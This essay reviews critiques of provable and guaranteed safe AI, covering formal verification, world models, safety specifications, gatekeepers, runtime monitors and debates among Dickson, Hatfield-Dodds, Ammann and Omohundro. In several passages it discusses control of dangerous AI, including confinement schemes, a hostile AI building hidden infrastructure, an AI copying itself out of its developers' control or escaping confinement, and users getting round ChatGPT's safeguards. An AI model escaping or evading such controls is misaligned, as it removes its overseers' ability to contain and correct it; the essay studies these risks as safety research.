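# Skeptical critiques of provable safety for general-purpose AI

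## What provable safety promises for AI

Provable safety is a proposal to let powerful AI systems act only when a mathematical proof shows that the action stays within stated safety limits. The idea comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers describe a system mathematically, state a property it should have, and prove from the description, in steps a machine can check, that the system has it. Engineers already use this method on chip designs and some critical software. The proposal would extend it to far more general systems and to harms in the physical world.

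Developers currently judge an AI model mostly by testing it. They give it a set of questions, or ask skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving, and release it if little goes wrong. Testing can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, because the next user may try something the testers did not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months, only for users to get round its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof would cover every input, including those the testers did not try.

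### A proof about a six-line program

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces program proof to three articles, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare's example divides one whole number by another using only addition and subtraction. Filliâtre, in *Euclidean division*, gives a version for Why3, a verification tool. Here it is in plainer notation, for whole numbers a ≥ 0 and b > 0:

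```
q := 0
r := a
while r ≥ b:
    q := q + 1
    r := r − b
return q
```

The property to prove is that when the program returns, q × b + r = a and 0 ≤ r < b, which means that q is the quotient and r the remainder. Running the program on 17 and 5 correctly gives 3 with remainder 2, but this doesn't show that the program is correct for 18 and 5.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every round. Here the invariant is that q × b + r = a and r ≥ 0. It holds at the start because 0 × b + a = a. Each round adds b to q × b and subtracts b from r, so the sum does not change, and r cannot fall below zero because a round runs only when r ≥ b. The loop must stop because r shrinks by at least 1 each round and never goes negative. When it stops, r < b, which together with the invariant gives the property to be proved. This short proof covers infinitely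 many inputs, and a tool such as Why3 can check it mechanically.

It rests on some assumptions, the most important of which concern arithmetic. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) distinguished the infinite arithmetic of mathematics from three ways a machine might handle overflow, which occurs when a result exceeds the largest number the machine can store. The division program cannot overflow, because neither q nor r ever exceeds a. But in *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported an overflow bug in a binary search (a program that finds an entry in a sorted list by repeated halving) that Jon Bentley had proved correct, tested and printed in a well-known book. The program finds a midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum, and in a very long list the sum overflows. When Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, gave the midpoint formula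 to a verification tool with the integers modelled as 32-bit numbers, the tool reported the overflow. According to *a survey of binary search*, programmers have argued ever since over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type. Both views have some merit, since the algorithm is correct for the whole numbers of mathematics but the machine used integers of limited size.

The division proof also leaves out running time. With a at one billion and b at 1, the program takes a billion rounds and still meets its specification, which sets no time limit. The proof assumes that the compiler and processor carry out the program as written. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware.

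### The 2023 proposal

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research, proposes using mathematical proof to control advanced AI. Its subtitle calls this approach "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). It starts from the premise that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Tegmark stated the goal more strongly in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, where he said he wants harm to be as impossible as breaking a law of physics.

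Much of what Tegmark and Omohundro want to prove concerns machines other than the AI. They consider a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make the DNA, and spread the virus with drones. Under the proposal, every machine along that route would require a proof of safety before it acted. The design program would not release the design, the data-centre chips would not run an uncertified program, the chip factory would not sell chips without the check, and neither the DNA synthesizer nor the drone would start. Tegmark and Omohundro call such devices provably compliant hardware, and the rules inside them provable contracts. A secure chip checks a formal condition before it permits a physical action, and erases its cryptographic keys if its sensors detect tampering. The proposal would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then extend to GPUs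 (the processors that run AI), the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those factories.

The protected hardware would run only proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that running it meets a given specification. George Necula introduced the idea in a 1998 thesis, for modest properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never treats one kind of data as another). Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can extend it much further by doing most of the work. People, with AI assistance, would write the specification, and AI would discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof. Nobody would need to understand the proof, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The AI would not be allowed to write the checker, but a checker can be short. One for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

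The end product would usually be ordinary code rather than a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro regard the inner workings of language models as too messy to verify easily, so they would use networks for learning and then convert what the networks have learned into code. In his talk, Tegmark described a small demonstration with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automated procedure to extract the algorithm as Python, and then proved in the verification language Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. He called it a toy example, and binary addition is far simpler than what a chatbot does. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede in their 2023 paper that an AI able to write out all its own knowledge as code may have to be an AGI already, which some researchers think is too late. As an alternative, they suggest having a second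 AI study the first one's network from outside.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that this is the only path on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that, because a computer has finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof there must be some way to violate it, that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and that a malicious one will use it. They add that the proof must be written down, because people would otherwise have to act on beliefs and evidence, and a clever adversary can manufacture evidence.

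For a finite machine with a complete mathematical description, the first step is sound, and it hardly needs Gödel, since in principle one could list all the states. But it leaves the length of the proof unknown, and it applies only to properties that somebody has stated formally. Tegmark and Omohundro do not claim to have a formal statement of "don't harm humans". They answer that proving easier properties would already be very valuable, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

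### The 2024 framework

The following year Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, among them Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a wider family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI (GSAI). They are more cautious than the 2023 paper about calling their approach the only one. They allow that other routes to a quantitative guarantee may exist, and they want a portfolio of research that includes testing. However, they argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in the most capable systems, partly because it depends on the test inputs resembling those the system will meet in use.

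Besides the AI itself, a GSAI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The division program didn't need one because its property concerned only its inputs and outputs. But whether a drug recommendation harms a patient depends on the patient, so a proof about the recommendation has to include a mathematical description of the human body. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks, relative to the world model, that an output or a policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) meets the specification.

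Dalrymple and colleagues also state this in symbols. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes. It returns a set because some uncertainties can't be given a probability. For example, the model can include many ways a person might act without assigning a probability to each, and the verifier then has to check the specification against all of them. A specification ψ assigns to each policy π and model m a value between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. They write that society would ideally decide the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation.

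Each component comes in grades.

| Component | Lowest level | Levels between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model; assumptions sit in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator. 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones. 3: causal models that experts have fully audited. 4: models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |
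| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 1: a pool of human judges. 2: natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets. 3: hand-written rules for limited properties. 4: logic with neural components standing for human concepts. 5: AI-written parts that people audit. 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 1–3: tests, from ad hoc to randomised. 4–5: automated search for failures. 6–7: search that would cover every input given unlimited time. 8: the same, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed. 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | The same bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

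The order reflects how much safety each level would bring if it worked, not how feasible it is, so the last column contains things that nobody knows how to build. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a verifier at level 8 or above. They expect real systems to mix levels, for example by using rigorous models of sensors and weaker ones of social life.

Their worked examples differ just as widely. In one, an AI translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires that the two programs behave alike and that the new one lack certain classes of security flaw. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do. This is close to ordinary software verification. In another, a "climate agent" proposes geoengineering schemes, and its world model has to describe the climate under each possible intervention.

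### The guarantee as a conditional

What a GSAI proof delivers has the following form:

*If the world model is sound and the safety specification is adequate, then the probability of a violation is at most ε.*

A model is sound if its predictions allow for everything that can really happen. A specification is adequate if it counts as a violation every outcome people would call unsafe. The verifier establishes the "at most ε" bound relative to the model, but it does not establish that the model is sound or that the specification is adequate.

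In *Safeguarded AI*, his programme thesis for the UK research funder ARIA, Dalrymple (2024) writes a guarantee of this kind over a family of starting conditions. For every condition in the family, the chance of an unsafe course of events is at most p per cent. His sample specification compares two versions of the same world, with all the unknowns resolved in the same way, one in which the AI controller acts and one in which it does nothing. The probability that someone comes to harm in the first but not in the second must be below 10⁻⁴. The formula's logic is exact, but somebody still has to define its predicate "Harmed".

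The calculation can account for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, and a proof shows that the policy meets its specification over n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that we should then expect the policy to meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million and a controller acts once a second, the formula gives about 92 per cent over one day and about 37 per cent over a million steps, which is less than twelve days. These are lower bounds and the truth may be much better, but they suggest why the paper recommends approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. It also recommends a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model during operation and hands over to a trusted backup when the two diverge. A backup is needed where switching off would be unsafe, as in a moving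 car. Somebody has to estimate δ from experience, because the proof does not supply it.

Two terms describe what can go wrong with the conditions. The *model gap* is the difference between the world model and the real world. Bentley's search program failed because of a small one, the difference between whole numbers and 32-bit integers. The *specification gap* is the difference between the safety specification and what people mean by safe. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, the program could meet it by returning an empty list. Advocates know about both gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro list among their open problems how to bound the error when treating a physical device, such as a lock or a DNA synthesizer, as a computation. Ammann (2026) writes in version 2.0 of the ARIA programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that as proof search scales up,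 trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. Critics dispute whether anyone can make the gaps small enough for general-purpose AI.

### Weights, outputs and infrastructure

It also matters a good deal what the proof is about. Advocates have had at least three different objects in mind.

One possible subject of a proof is the trained network, specifically its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine its behaviour. The proof would show that the network, when controlling a system, behaves acceptably in every situation the world model allows. In his thesis, Dalrymple aims to do this for controllers in particular domains, such as balancing an electricity grid, and proposes training networks specifically to be easy to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro mostly hope to avoid the task by replacing the network with ordinary code.

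A proof can also cover an individual output, such as a program, a plan or a DNA sequence. The network can then remain a black box, because the proof concerns only what it has produced. A trusted component, called a gatekeeper, lets an output take effect only if its proof checks. The AI that wrote the output may also write the proof, and nobody has to trust the AI because the proof can be checked independently. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with older schemes for "boxing" an AI, which restrict the channels through which it can reach the world, whereas a gatekeeper examines what comes through the channel. In Dalrymple's ARIA thesis, "gatekeeper" refers to a larger workflow. Frontier models help experts to write the world model and the specification, people audit each change, another AI searches for a proof, and a formally verified checker decides whether the system may go into use.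 This workflow checks a whole network once, at deployment, whereas a gatekeeper for outputs must check every action.

The third object is the infrastructure around the AI, such as the login system, the GPU or the synthesizer. The properties to be proved can be much narrower here, and a proof may not need to mention AI at all. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) focuses mostly on this infrastructure. It proposes using AI to rewrite the world's flawed software and hardware in verified form, so that a hostile system, or a person using one, has fewer vulnerabilities to attack.

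People on both sides easily switch between these objects, as the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post shows. One commenter had taken the proposal as a promise of safety from superhuman AI. Omohundro replied by talking about formalising prediction markets and voting rules so that people could be confident the infrastructure implements them. The commenter answered that this was more feasible but did nothing about AI-made bioweapons. Omohundro said that only the initial stage was so modest, and that the more advanced solutions could not exist without it.

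An objection to one kind of proof may not apply to the others. Even if nobody can prove anything useful about the weights of a large language model, it might still be possible to build a synthesizer that provably refuses a fixed list of sequences. A proof that a server rejects bad passwords is no evidence that a chatbot's advice is harmless. But the three kinds of proof are not fully independent. A gatekeeper protects people only if the AI cannot act except through it, and that claim about infrastructure would need its own proof.

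## The published critiques and replies, 2023 to 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro published their proposal in September 2023, and Dalrymple and colleagues published theirs in May 2024. In early 2025 Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, posted a long reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, on the forum LessWrong. She named an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques she knew of. Much of the argument took place in the comments under these posts, where both sides conceded more than they had in their papers.

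### Dickson's essay, August 2024

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* appeared on LessWrong in August 2024. It starts from the absence of examples. Nobody has a proof that a drone will not crash, or that a DNA synthesizer cannot make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even without AI, so Dickson reasons that if they were remotely practical, several would already exist. He then lists five limitations, mostly as predictions about the near term:

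1. Nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best there will be guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour, over short periods.
2. Nobody will obtain strong proofs against threats that are hard to model formally, which include most or all of the threats of greatest concern.
3. For most threats, the detailed data about starting conditions that a precise model needs will not be available.
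4. Advances in AI will not help enough until it is too late. AI is getting better at proving theorems, but the harder work is modelling and specification, and an AI able to do that work might itself be the danger.
5. People who receive a proof have no straightforward way to tell that the machine in front of them is the one it describes, without backdoors or manufacturing defects.

Dickson calls formal methods useful for checking the models on board a self-driving car, but he objects that most advocates seem to promise a failure rate of zero. He says they would be much more reasonable if they claimed only rough estimates of failure rates.

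Several commenters thought this was unfair. One granted that Dickson's criticism of the more extreme 2023 claims was somewhat reasonable, if uncharitable, but said he then treated the 2024 framework as essentially the same and never engaged with it. For example, the commenter said Dickson had demanded simulations of whole human bodies when the actual proposal was a synthesizer that refuses certain pathogens. The distinction is a good one, but the modest synthesizer comes from Tegmark and Omohundro in 2023, while the broader aim Dickson was attacking, a bound on the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence, comes from the 2024 paper.

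Another commenter pointed out that the 2024 framework asks for a known bound on the probability of failure, not necessarily zero. Dickson replied that the bound would have to be very close to zero for the threats people care about. He argued that a guarantee that a synthesizer will make a bioweapon at most 1 per cent of the time is of little interest when a single failure matters so much and people are trying to cause one. He noted that Dalrymple and colleagues themselves cite such adversaries as a reason testing is not enough. He asked for an example of a looser guarantee that would still be useful, and suspected that even a proof offering 50 per cent confidence would need nearly as much modelling as one offering almost 100 per cent.

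He conceded that the limitations he described do not apply to some of the framework's lower levels, because those levels do not involve formal verification. He said he would welcome work on them, though he guessed the results would look a lot like existing safety methods.

The disagreement about zero is smaller than it looks. A probabilistic bound of one in a million would be very strong for many purposes, but somebody would still have to prove that it holds for a physical system. Dickson's first three limitations apply to that proof almost as much as to a proof of zero.

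### Omohundro's reply to Dickson

In a comment on the essay, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence that they are hard to apply, and that the transition to provably safe technology might involve great hardship and loss of life. However, he expected both the need for formal methods and the means of applying them to change quickly, because AI would soon be a more powerful adversary and much better at mathematics. He said several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He added that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be provably safe.

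Dickson had written that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Omohundro disagreed, answering that the fundamental laws governing everyday phenomena are completely known, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in them. One commenter offered to bet against the first claim, and argued that even so, nobody can get from quantum field theory to a detailed account of how water freezes without repeatedly consulting experiments. The commenter thought this gap would defeat formal verification. Another commenter defended Omohundro at length on the physics, but added that he probably agreed with the sceptic about verification. This seems logically right to me, because a proof needs a usable model with a known error, and complete fundamental laws would not give an engineer one.

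A third commenter asked whether Omohundro thought he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. He answered that his focus was on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. The commenter accepted that this could usefully supplement other safety work, but pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this problem could be huge. His designs for a safe end state require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that would be the riskiest.

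### Hatfield-Dodds's talk

The other critique Ammann had in mind was *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a short talk by Hatfield-Dodds published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs by generating inputs at random. He says he quite likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he objects to papers that claim too much for it. He disputes three claims in particular.

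The first is that people could verify a model's weights. He considers even a small model of a few billion parameters far too large for existing tools. The second is that a world model and a safety specification would solve the problem. He thinks they only move the problem, because somebody then has to show that the world model matches a partly unknown reality. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. The third is that AI could write verified software to replace generally capable AI. He welcomes the software, but expects machine learning to outperform it at many tasks. He also thinks an AI sold purely as a tool would not stay one, because a user can repeatedly ask it what to do next and then do it.

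Omohundro saw the talk only later and answered it under Ammann's post. He accepted that the point about weights holds for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and said this was why he and his co-authors put gatekeepers between the network and the world. He replied to the point about the complexity of reality by saying that every engineering discipline already simplifies the world enough to design for it. He also agreed that turning a tool into an agent is easy, and saw this as a reason to build infrastructure that neither tools nor agents can subvert.

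Omohundro's more general answer was that Hatfield-Dodds had the implication backwards. He claims that a complex system without a proof is very likely unsafe, not that proof makes safety easy, and he says powerful AI will find the flaws. He blamed decades of insecure software partly on sceptics of formal methods, going back to a 1979 paper by three computer scientists. But even if unproved systems are unsafe, that does not show that useful proofs are available for the systems people want to build, which is what Hatfield-Dodds disputed.

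### Ammann's response, early 2025

Ammann defended a more limited position than the one in the 2023 paper. She argued that GSAI deserves serious investment, though it might fail and would not solve every AI risk. She added that she did not speak for all her co-authors.

Her main reply to the first three limitations is that a world model can be useful without being precise, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, which allows for every real outcome and usually for others too. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody knows the exact temperature or starting conditions. With a runtime monitor and a backup, proofs over short periods can be enough, provided the backup can always recover from wherever the main controller has taken the system.

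She called the choice between certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy, pointing to the range of verifiers in the 2024 framework. But she acknowledged that when a proof shows only that a calculation would be right if it ran long enough, an estimate from a finite run cannot be fully trusted. Most people would understand a guarantee to mean something stronger than this.

On Dickson's fourth limitation, she expected AI assistants to help experts write models and specifications much as they already helped programmers, with people still auditing the result. On the fifth, she proposed cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, but agreed that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

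Her concessions narrowed the proposal. She largely agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable. She thought GSAI unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to define safety formally, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She considered it suitable for well-understood, non-chaotic domains, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She also set an upper limit on the AI it could contain, excluding systems able to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

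### The charge of shifting claims

Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that he was still frustrated. He wrote that when advocates discuss whether GSAI is feasible, they say it is suited to closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language, but when they argue that it is important, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He also wrote that they describe GSAI as a complement to current practice while calling current practice irresponsible and inadequate.

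If this is correct, the case for the approach is incomplete. Guarantees seem urgent because of general systems that talk to people and write code for any purpose, but they seem achievable for systems like grid controllers. A proof about a grid controller does not reduce the danger from a general system unless something connects the two.

Hatfield-Dodds acknowledged that the conflicting claims often come from different advocates, though he said this didn't make them less frustrating. That is a fair defence of Tegmark and Omohundro, who called proof the only path in 2023, and of Ammann, who called GSAI one part of a portfolio in 2025, because they don't have to defend each other's claims. But Ammann makes conflicting claims within her own post. She places the feasible applications in narrow domains, and also says that the approach is meant for AI that could manipulate people, copy itself out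 of its developers' control, or carry out its own research.

Ammann connects the two by keeping the dangerous general system contained and releasing only outputs that pass a check in one of the narrow domains. This is consistent, but it means giving up whatever else the system could do, including conversation. A commenter with a background in program synthesis asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain under such a restriction. Ammann's post gives no figure, only her view that there are more suitable domains than one might think. The fraction matters a lot because developers who accept the restriction would compete with developers who do not.

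Hatfield-Dodds also thought it laughable to claim that anyone could build sound overapproximations tight enough to be useful, or verify non-trivial safety properties. He liked runtime monitoring, but said it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That objection applies more to the word "guarantee" than to the design. The proof is conditional on the world model, so it makes sense to also have a monitor that checks the model. However, the monitor is of little use if the first visible departure from the model is already a disaster.

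Finally, he called GSAI "vaporware", meaning a product that people announce but never deliver. He had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and had turned down co-authorship because he did not believe the paper's core claims. He said he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet about a mechanical lock.

Another commenter found "vaporware" unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old, no GSAI researcher he knew of had promised significant projects for 2024, and several thought the right plan was to clarify concepts while waiting for better AI tools. He agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but expected projects funded by ARIA and others to serve as tests. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the agency later moved £18 million from machine learning to tooling because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected.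 The commenter's objection was reasonable in early 2025, but it is weaker now that the paper is more than two years old.

### One imperfect layer, or a guarantee

Supporters also disagreed with each other in the same thread. Safety engineers sometimes compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but work together as long as the holes do not line up. One commenter who works on GSAI described it as a source of such slices, and said that if others agreed, "guaranteed safe" was a misnomer. He agreed with most of Hatfield-Dodds's talk but still thought the work worth doing. Ammann replied that she did not think of the approach this way. A third participant suggested she meant that GSAI itself is not a collection of imperfect layers, although it is part of a wider portfolio that is.

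The difference affects how much safety depends on the proof. A world model with a few unknown errors may still be worth having if the proof is one of several safeguards and the others fail in different circumstances. The same errors could be fatal if people release a dangerous system because of the proof alone.

In October 2025, Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on the field, argued for layering imperfect defences. He wrote that a proof can close the gap between a program and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and the world. Attackers can also exploit side channels, which are physical traces, such as timing or power use, that the specification leaves out. He thought earlier position papers had caused problems by claiming that proofs could do more, and he renamed his newsletter, which had been named after GSAI. According to Dougherty, Omohundro told him by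 email that he would rather try to close the gap between specification and world than fully embrace layered defence.

Dougherty keeps two parts of the programme. He wants to harden critical software to make a takeover by an escaped AI more difficult, and to confine untrusted AIs so that they can affect the world only through code they have proved correct. He concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably still escape this confinement, but he is betting that AI will become very good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous. Like Hatfield-Dodds, he regards proving things about the AI itself as a nonstarter.

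### Later work, 2025 and 2026

In *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* (2025), Singh and Chawla propose using formal methods to prove that trained models satisfy safety properties, to steer training towards those properties, and to explain how models work. They presented the paper as a poster at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They acknowledge obstacles to wider adoption. Omohundro, Ammann and Dougherty had all set aside the first of these uses when it came to large models, so advocates of formal methods for AI safety do not share a single position.

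In June 2026, a keynote speaker from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign made a similarly ambitious case at PLDI (2026), a programming languages conference. The speaker said that formal methods can help build agents that provably obey formally specified constraints, including constraints against misalignment. This claim covers only constraints that have been formally specified, while Dickson's second limitation concerns threats for which nobody has such a specification.

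In the same month, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a paper on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). Commenters on Ammann's post had already argued about whether such work counts as AI safety. One said that better software security would be great but was not really a safety agenda, then added that it could be part of one. Another answered that the leading laboratories could not stop a determined state from stealing their models, which would defeat any plan that relied on keeping a powerful AI in responsible hands.

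Omohundro's forecast about theorem proving has held up well. In autumn 2026, Metz reported in *Cyber Defence* that OpenAI had announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and that several companies were building AI to verify software with similar techniques. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of one of these companies, told him that previously impossible things were now possible. But Dickson had already granted that AI would get better at proofs. His fourth limitation was about modelling and specification. Metz found less change there, because someone must still write down how an application should behave before an AI can verify it, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

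## The Mars lander and the self-driving car

Dickson's first objection is the model gap between the symbols a proof is about and the world in which people want safety. Dickson illustrates it with Mars landers and self-driving cars. Engineers already use formal verification in both, but Dickson argues that the proofs stop well short of showing that the spacecraft will land or that the car won't hit anyone.

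### What engineers proved about Perseverance

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the Perseverance mission for NASA, landed the rover on Mars on 18 February 2021 (JPL, *Touchdown! NASA’s Mars Perseverance Rover Safely Lands on Red Planet*, 2021). Dickson writes that JPL's engineers used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the lander's onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. He points out that this guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer.

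The proof was narrower than Dickson thought. He relies on an article by Hupcey and Campbell from Siemens, the vendor of the verification tool. *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars* describes work on one unit, the terrain-relative navigation system. During the descent, this system compared live pictures from a downward-facing camera with stored images of the landscape so that the lander could correct its course if they did not match. The system combined an ordinary processor with an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers configure for a particular job. The FPGA timed the sensor data and processed the images, while the processor rejected false landmark matches and estimated the lander's position. The formal checks the article describes covered the FPGA's logic, not the lander's flight software.

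Parts of the chip run on different clocks, and if one part reads a signal from another just as the signal is changing, the reading can hover between 0 and 1 before settling unpredictably. JPL's engineers used one tool to find the places where this could happen, and added circuits to stop the fault spreading. They used a second tool to look for similar trouble in the signals that reset parts of the chip. PropCheck then searched every state the design could reach for violations of stated properties, which simulation cannot do because it follows only some paths. Hupcey and Campbell say this makes the design free of bugs "in all legal input scenarios". But engineers had to write down both the properties and the legal inputs, and a picture in which the shadows fall differently from those on the stored map may be a legal input.

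JPL relied on tests for the landing itself. JPL's *Tricky Terrain Helping to Assure a Safe Rover Landing* (2021) refers to rigorous testing on Earth of the vision system the rover would use to find its position. A copy of the release on SciTechDaily gives the system's accuracy as about 60 metres or better and cites laboratory and field tests, including flights on an experimental rocket in 2014.

### How much of the risk was software

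Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would still leave 80 per cent of it. He takes the breakdown from a study by two physicists at Pondicherry University in India. Biswal and Annavarapu (2021), in *A Study on Mars Probe Failures*, counted 33 failed probes and 33 successful ones since 1960, excluding those still on their way. Smithsonian Magazine also reports that roughly half the craft that tried to reach the surface were lost.

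The text of the study attributes 9 per cent of failures to faulty software and programming errors, less than half of what Dickson reports. But it lists six such probes, and the accompanying table has 35 entries, so the share should be 17 per cent. The 9 per cent probably applies to each category separately, since each contains three probes. Dickson's figure is therefore a fair rounding of the combined share.

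However, this is a share of past failures, and a new mission may face a different mix of risks. The Soviet Union accounts for 71 per cent of the losses, and many early probes were lost to launch vehicle or engine failures. Eight failures remain if we count only probes launched since 1990 and exclude those that never deployed or were lost with another craft. Biswal and Annavarapu put four of these in the software categories. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that better software could matter more to a modern mission than Dickson allows.

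But the details of those four failures support his main argument. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter because a file used by ground software held thruster data in English units, while the trajectory models expected metric units. For Mars Polar Lander, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, NASA's review board thought the most likely cause was that the descent engine shut down too early, and traced this to a single routine. In the table, the European lander Schiaparelli's chain of failures starts with a gyroscope and reaches the software only later. A proof that the code met its specification would have prevented such losses only if the specification had covered the units in the file or how to handle a misleading sensor signal.

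### A proof about braking

Ammann replied to Dickson that a proof can use a sound overapproximation, a model that is deliberately cautious instead of exact. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes soundness from completeness, the property that everything true follows from the model. A safety proof needs soundness but can often do without completeness.

A car's brakes make a good example because the calculation is short. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when an obstacle appears, and its control system takes time t to react. The tyres then slow the car by friction, with a coefficient μ that gives the braking force as a fraction of the car's weight. A car of mass m has kinetic energy ½mv², and friction removes μmg of it per metre, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. So:

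*stopping distance = vt + v²/(2μg)*

At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s and g = 9.81 m/s², the car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake. Nobody knows the exact friction of the road ahead, so the model uses only a lower bound of 0.3 for μ. The stopping distance gets shorter as friction rises, so 0.3 is the worst case, and the formula gives 78 metres for it. This proves that the car stops within 78 metres on every level road where μ is at least 0.3.

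| Friction | Distance needed | Status of the 78-metre guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, for a dry road | about 33 m | Holds, with 45 m to spare |
| 0.3, the assumed minimum | about 78 m | Holds, with nothing to spare |
| 0.1, for ice | about 214 m | Void, because the assumption is false |

The guarantee on the dry road is sound even though the model is far from exact. But if the car can see only 33 metres ahead, it has to slow to about 45 km/h to keep the guarantee, when 72 km/h would have been safe.

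On ice the guarantee fails. A car that detects a stationary lorry 78 metres ahead will still be travelling at about 16 m/s (59 km/h) when it reaches it. Engineers could lower the assumed minimum friction coefficient to 0.1, but then a car travelling at 72 km/h would need 214 metres of clear road all year round. Every model of this kind involves the same trade-off. Allowing for a wider range of possibilities makes the model more likely to be sound but the resulting bound less useful, until the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out nothing of interest.

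The formula also assumes a level road. On a 5 per cent downhill slope with μ at 0.3, the car needs about 92 metres to stop, although friction is still within the assumed range. A proof checker would still accept the original proof, since it is correct for level roads. Dickson's objection still holds to the extent that the deduction cannot show that the list of assumptions is complete, so a person has to notice that slopes were left out.

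Ammann uses a table-tennis robot to show how accuracy differs from soundness. Google DeepMind trained the robot entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But, as Ammann acknowledges, its error has no certified limit, so it could not support a proof.

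### Uncertain starting conditions

Dickson's third limitation is missing data about the starting state. His main examples are biological, but the same worry applies to cars, since a car's software never has exact data on its speed or the state of the road.

Ammann answers that complete data would be critical only for a deterministic model, which predicts a single outcome from a single starting state. She prefers nondeterministic models, like those in the 2024 framework. They give a probability where engineers have good statistics, such as how often a brake line bursts, and only a range of values elsewhere. For the car, a combined guarantee might be that, for every friction coefficient of at least 0.3, the chance of failing to stop within 78 metres is at most one in a million.

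The same method handles measurement errors. If the speedometer may be off by up to 1 m/s, the proof must use 21 m/s, which raises the stopping distance from 78 to about 85 metres. The guarantee still holds if the car allows for the extra 7 metres.

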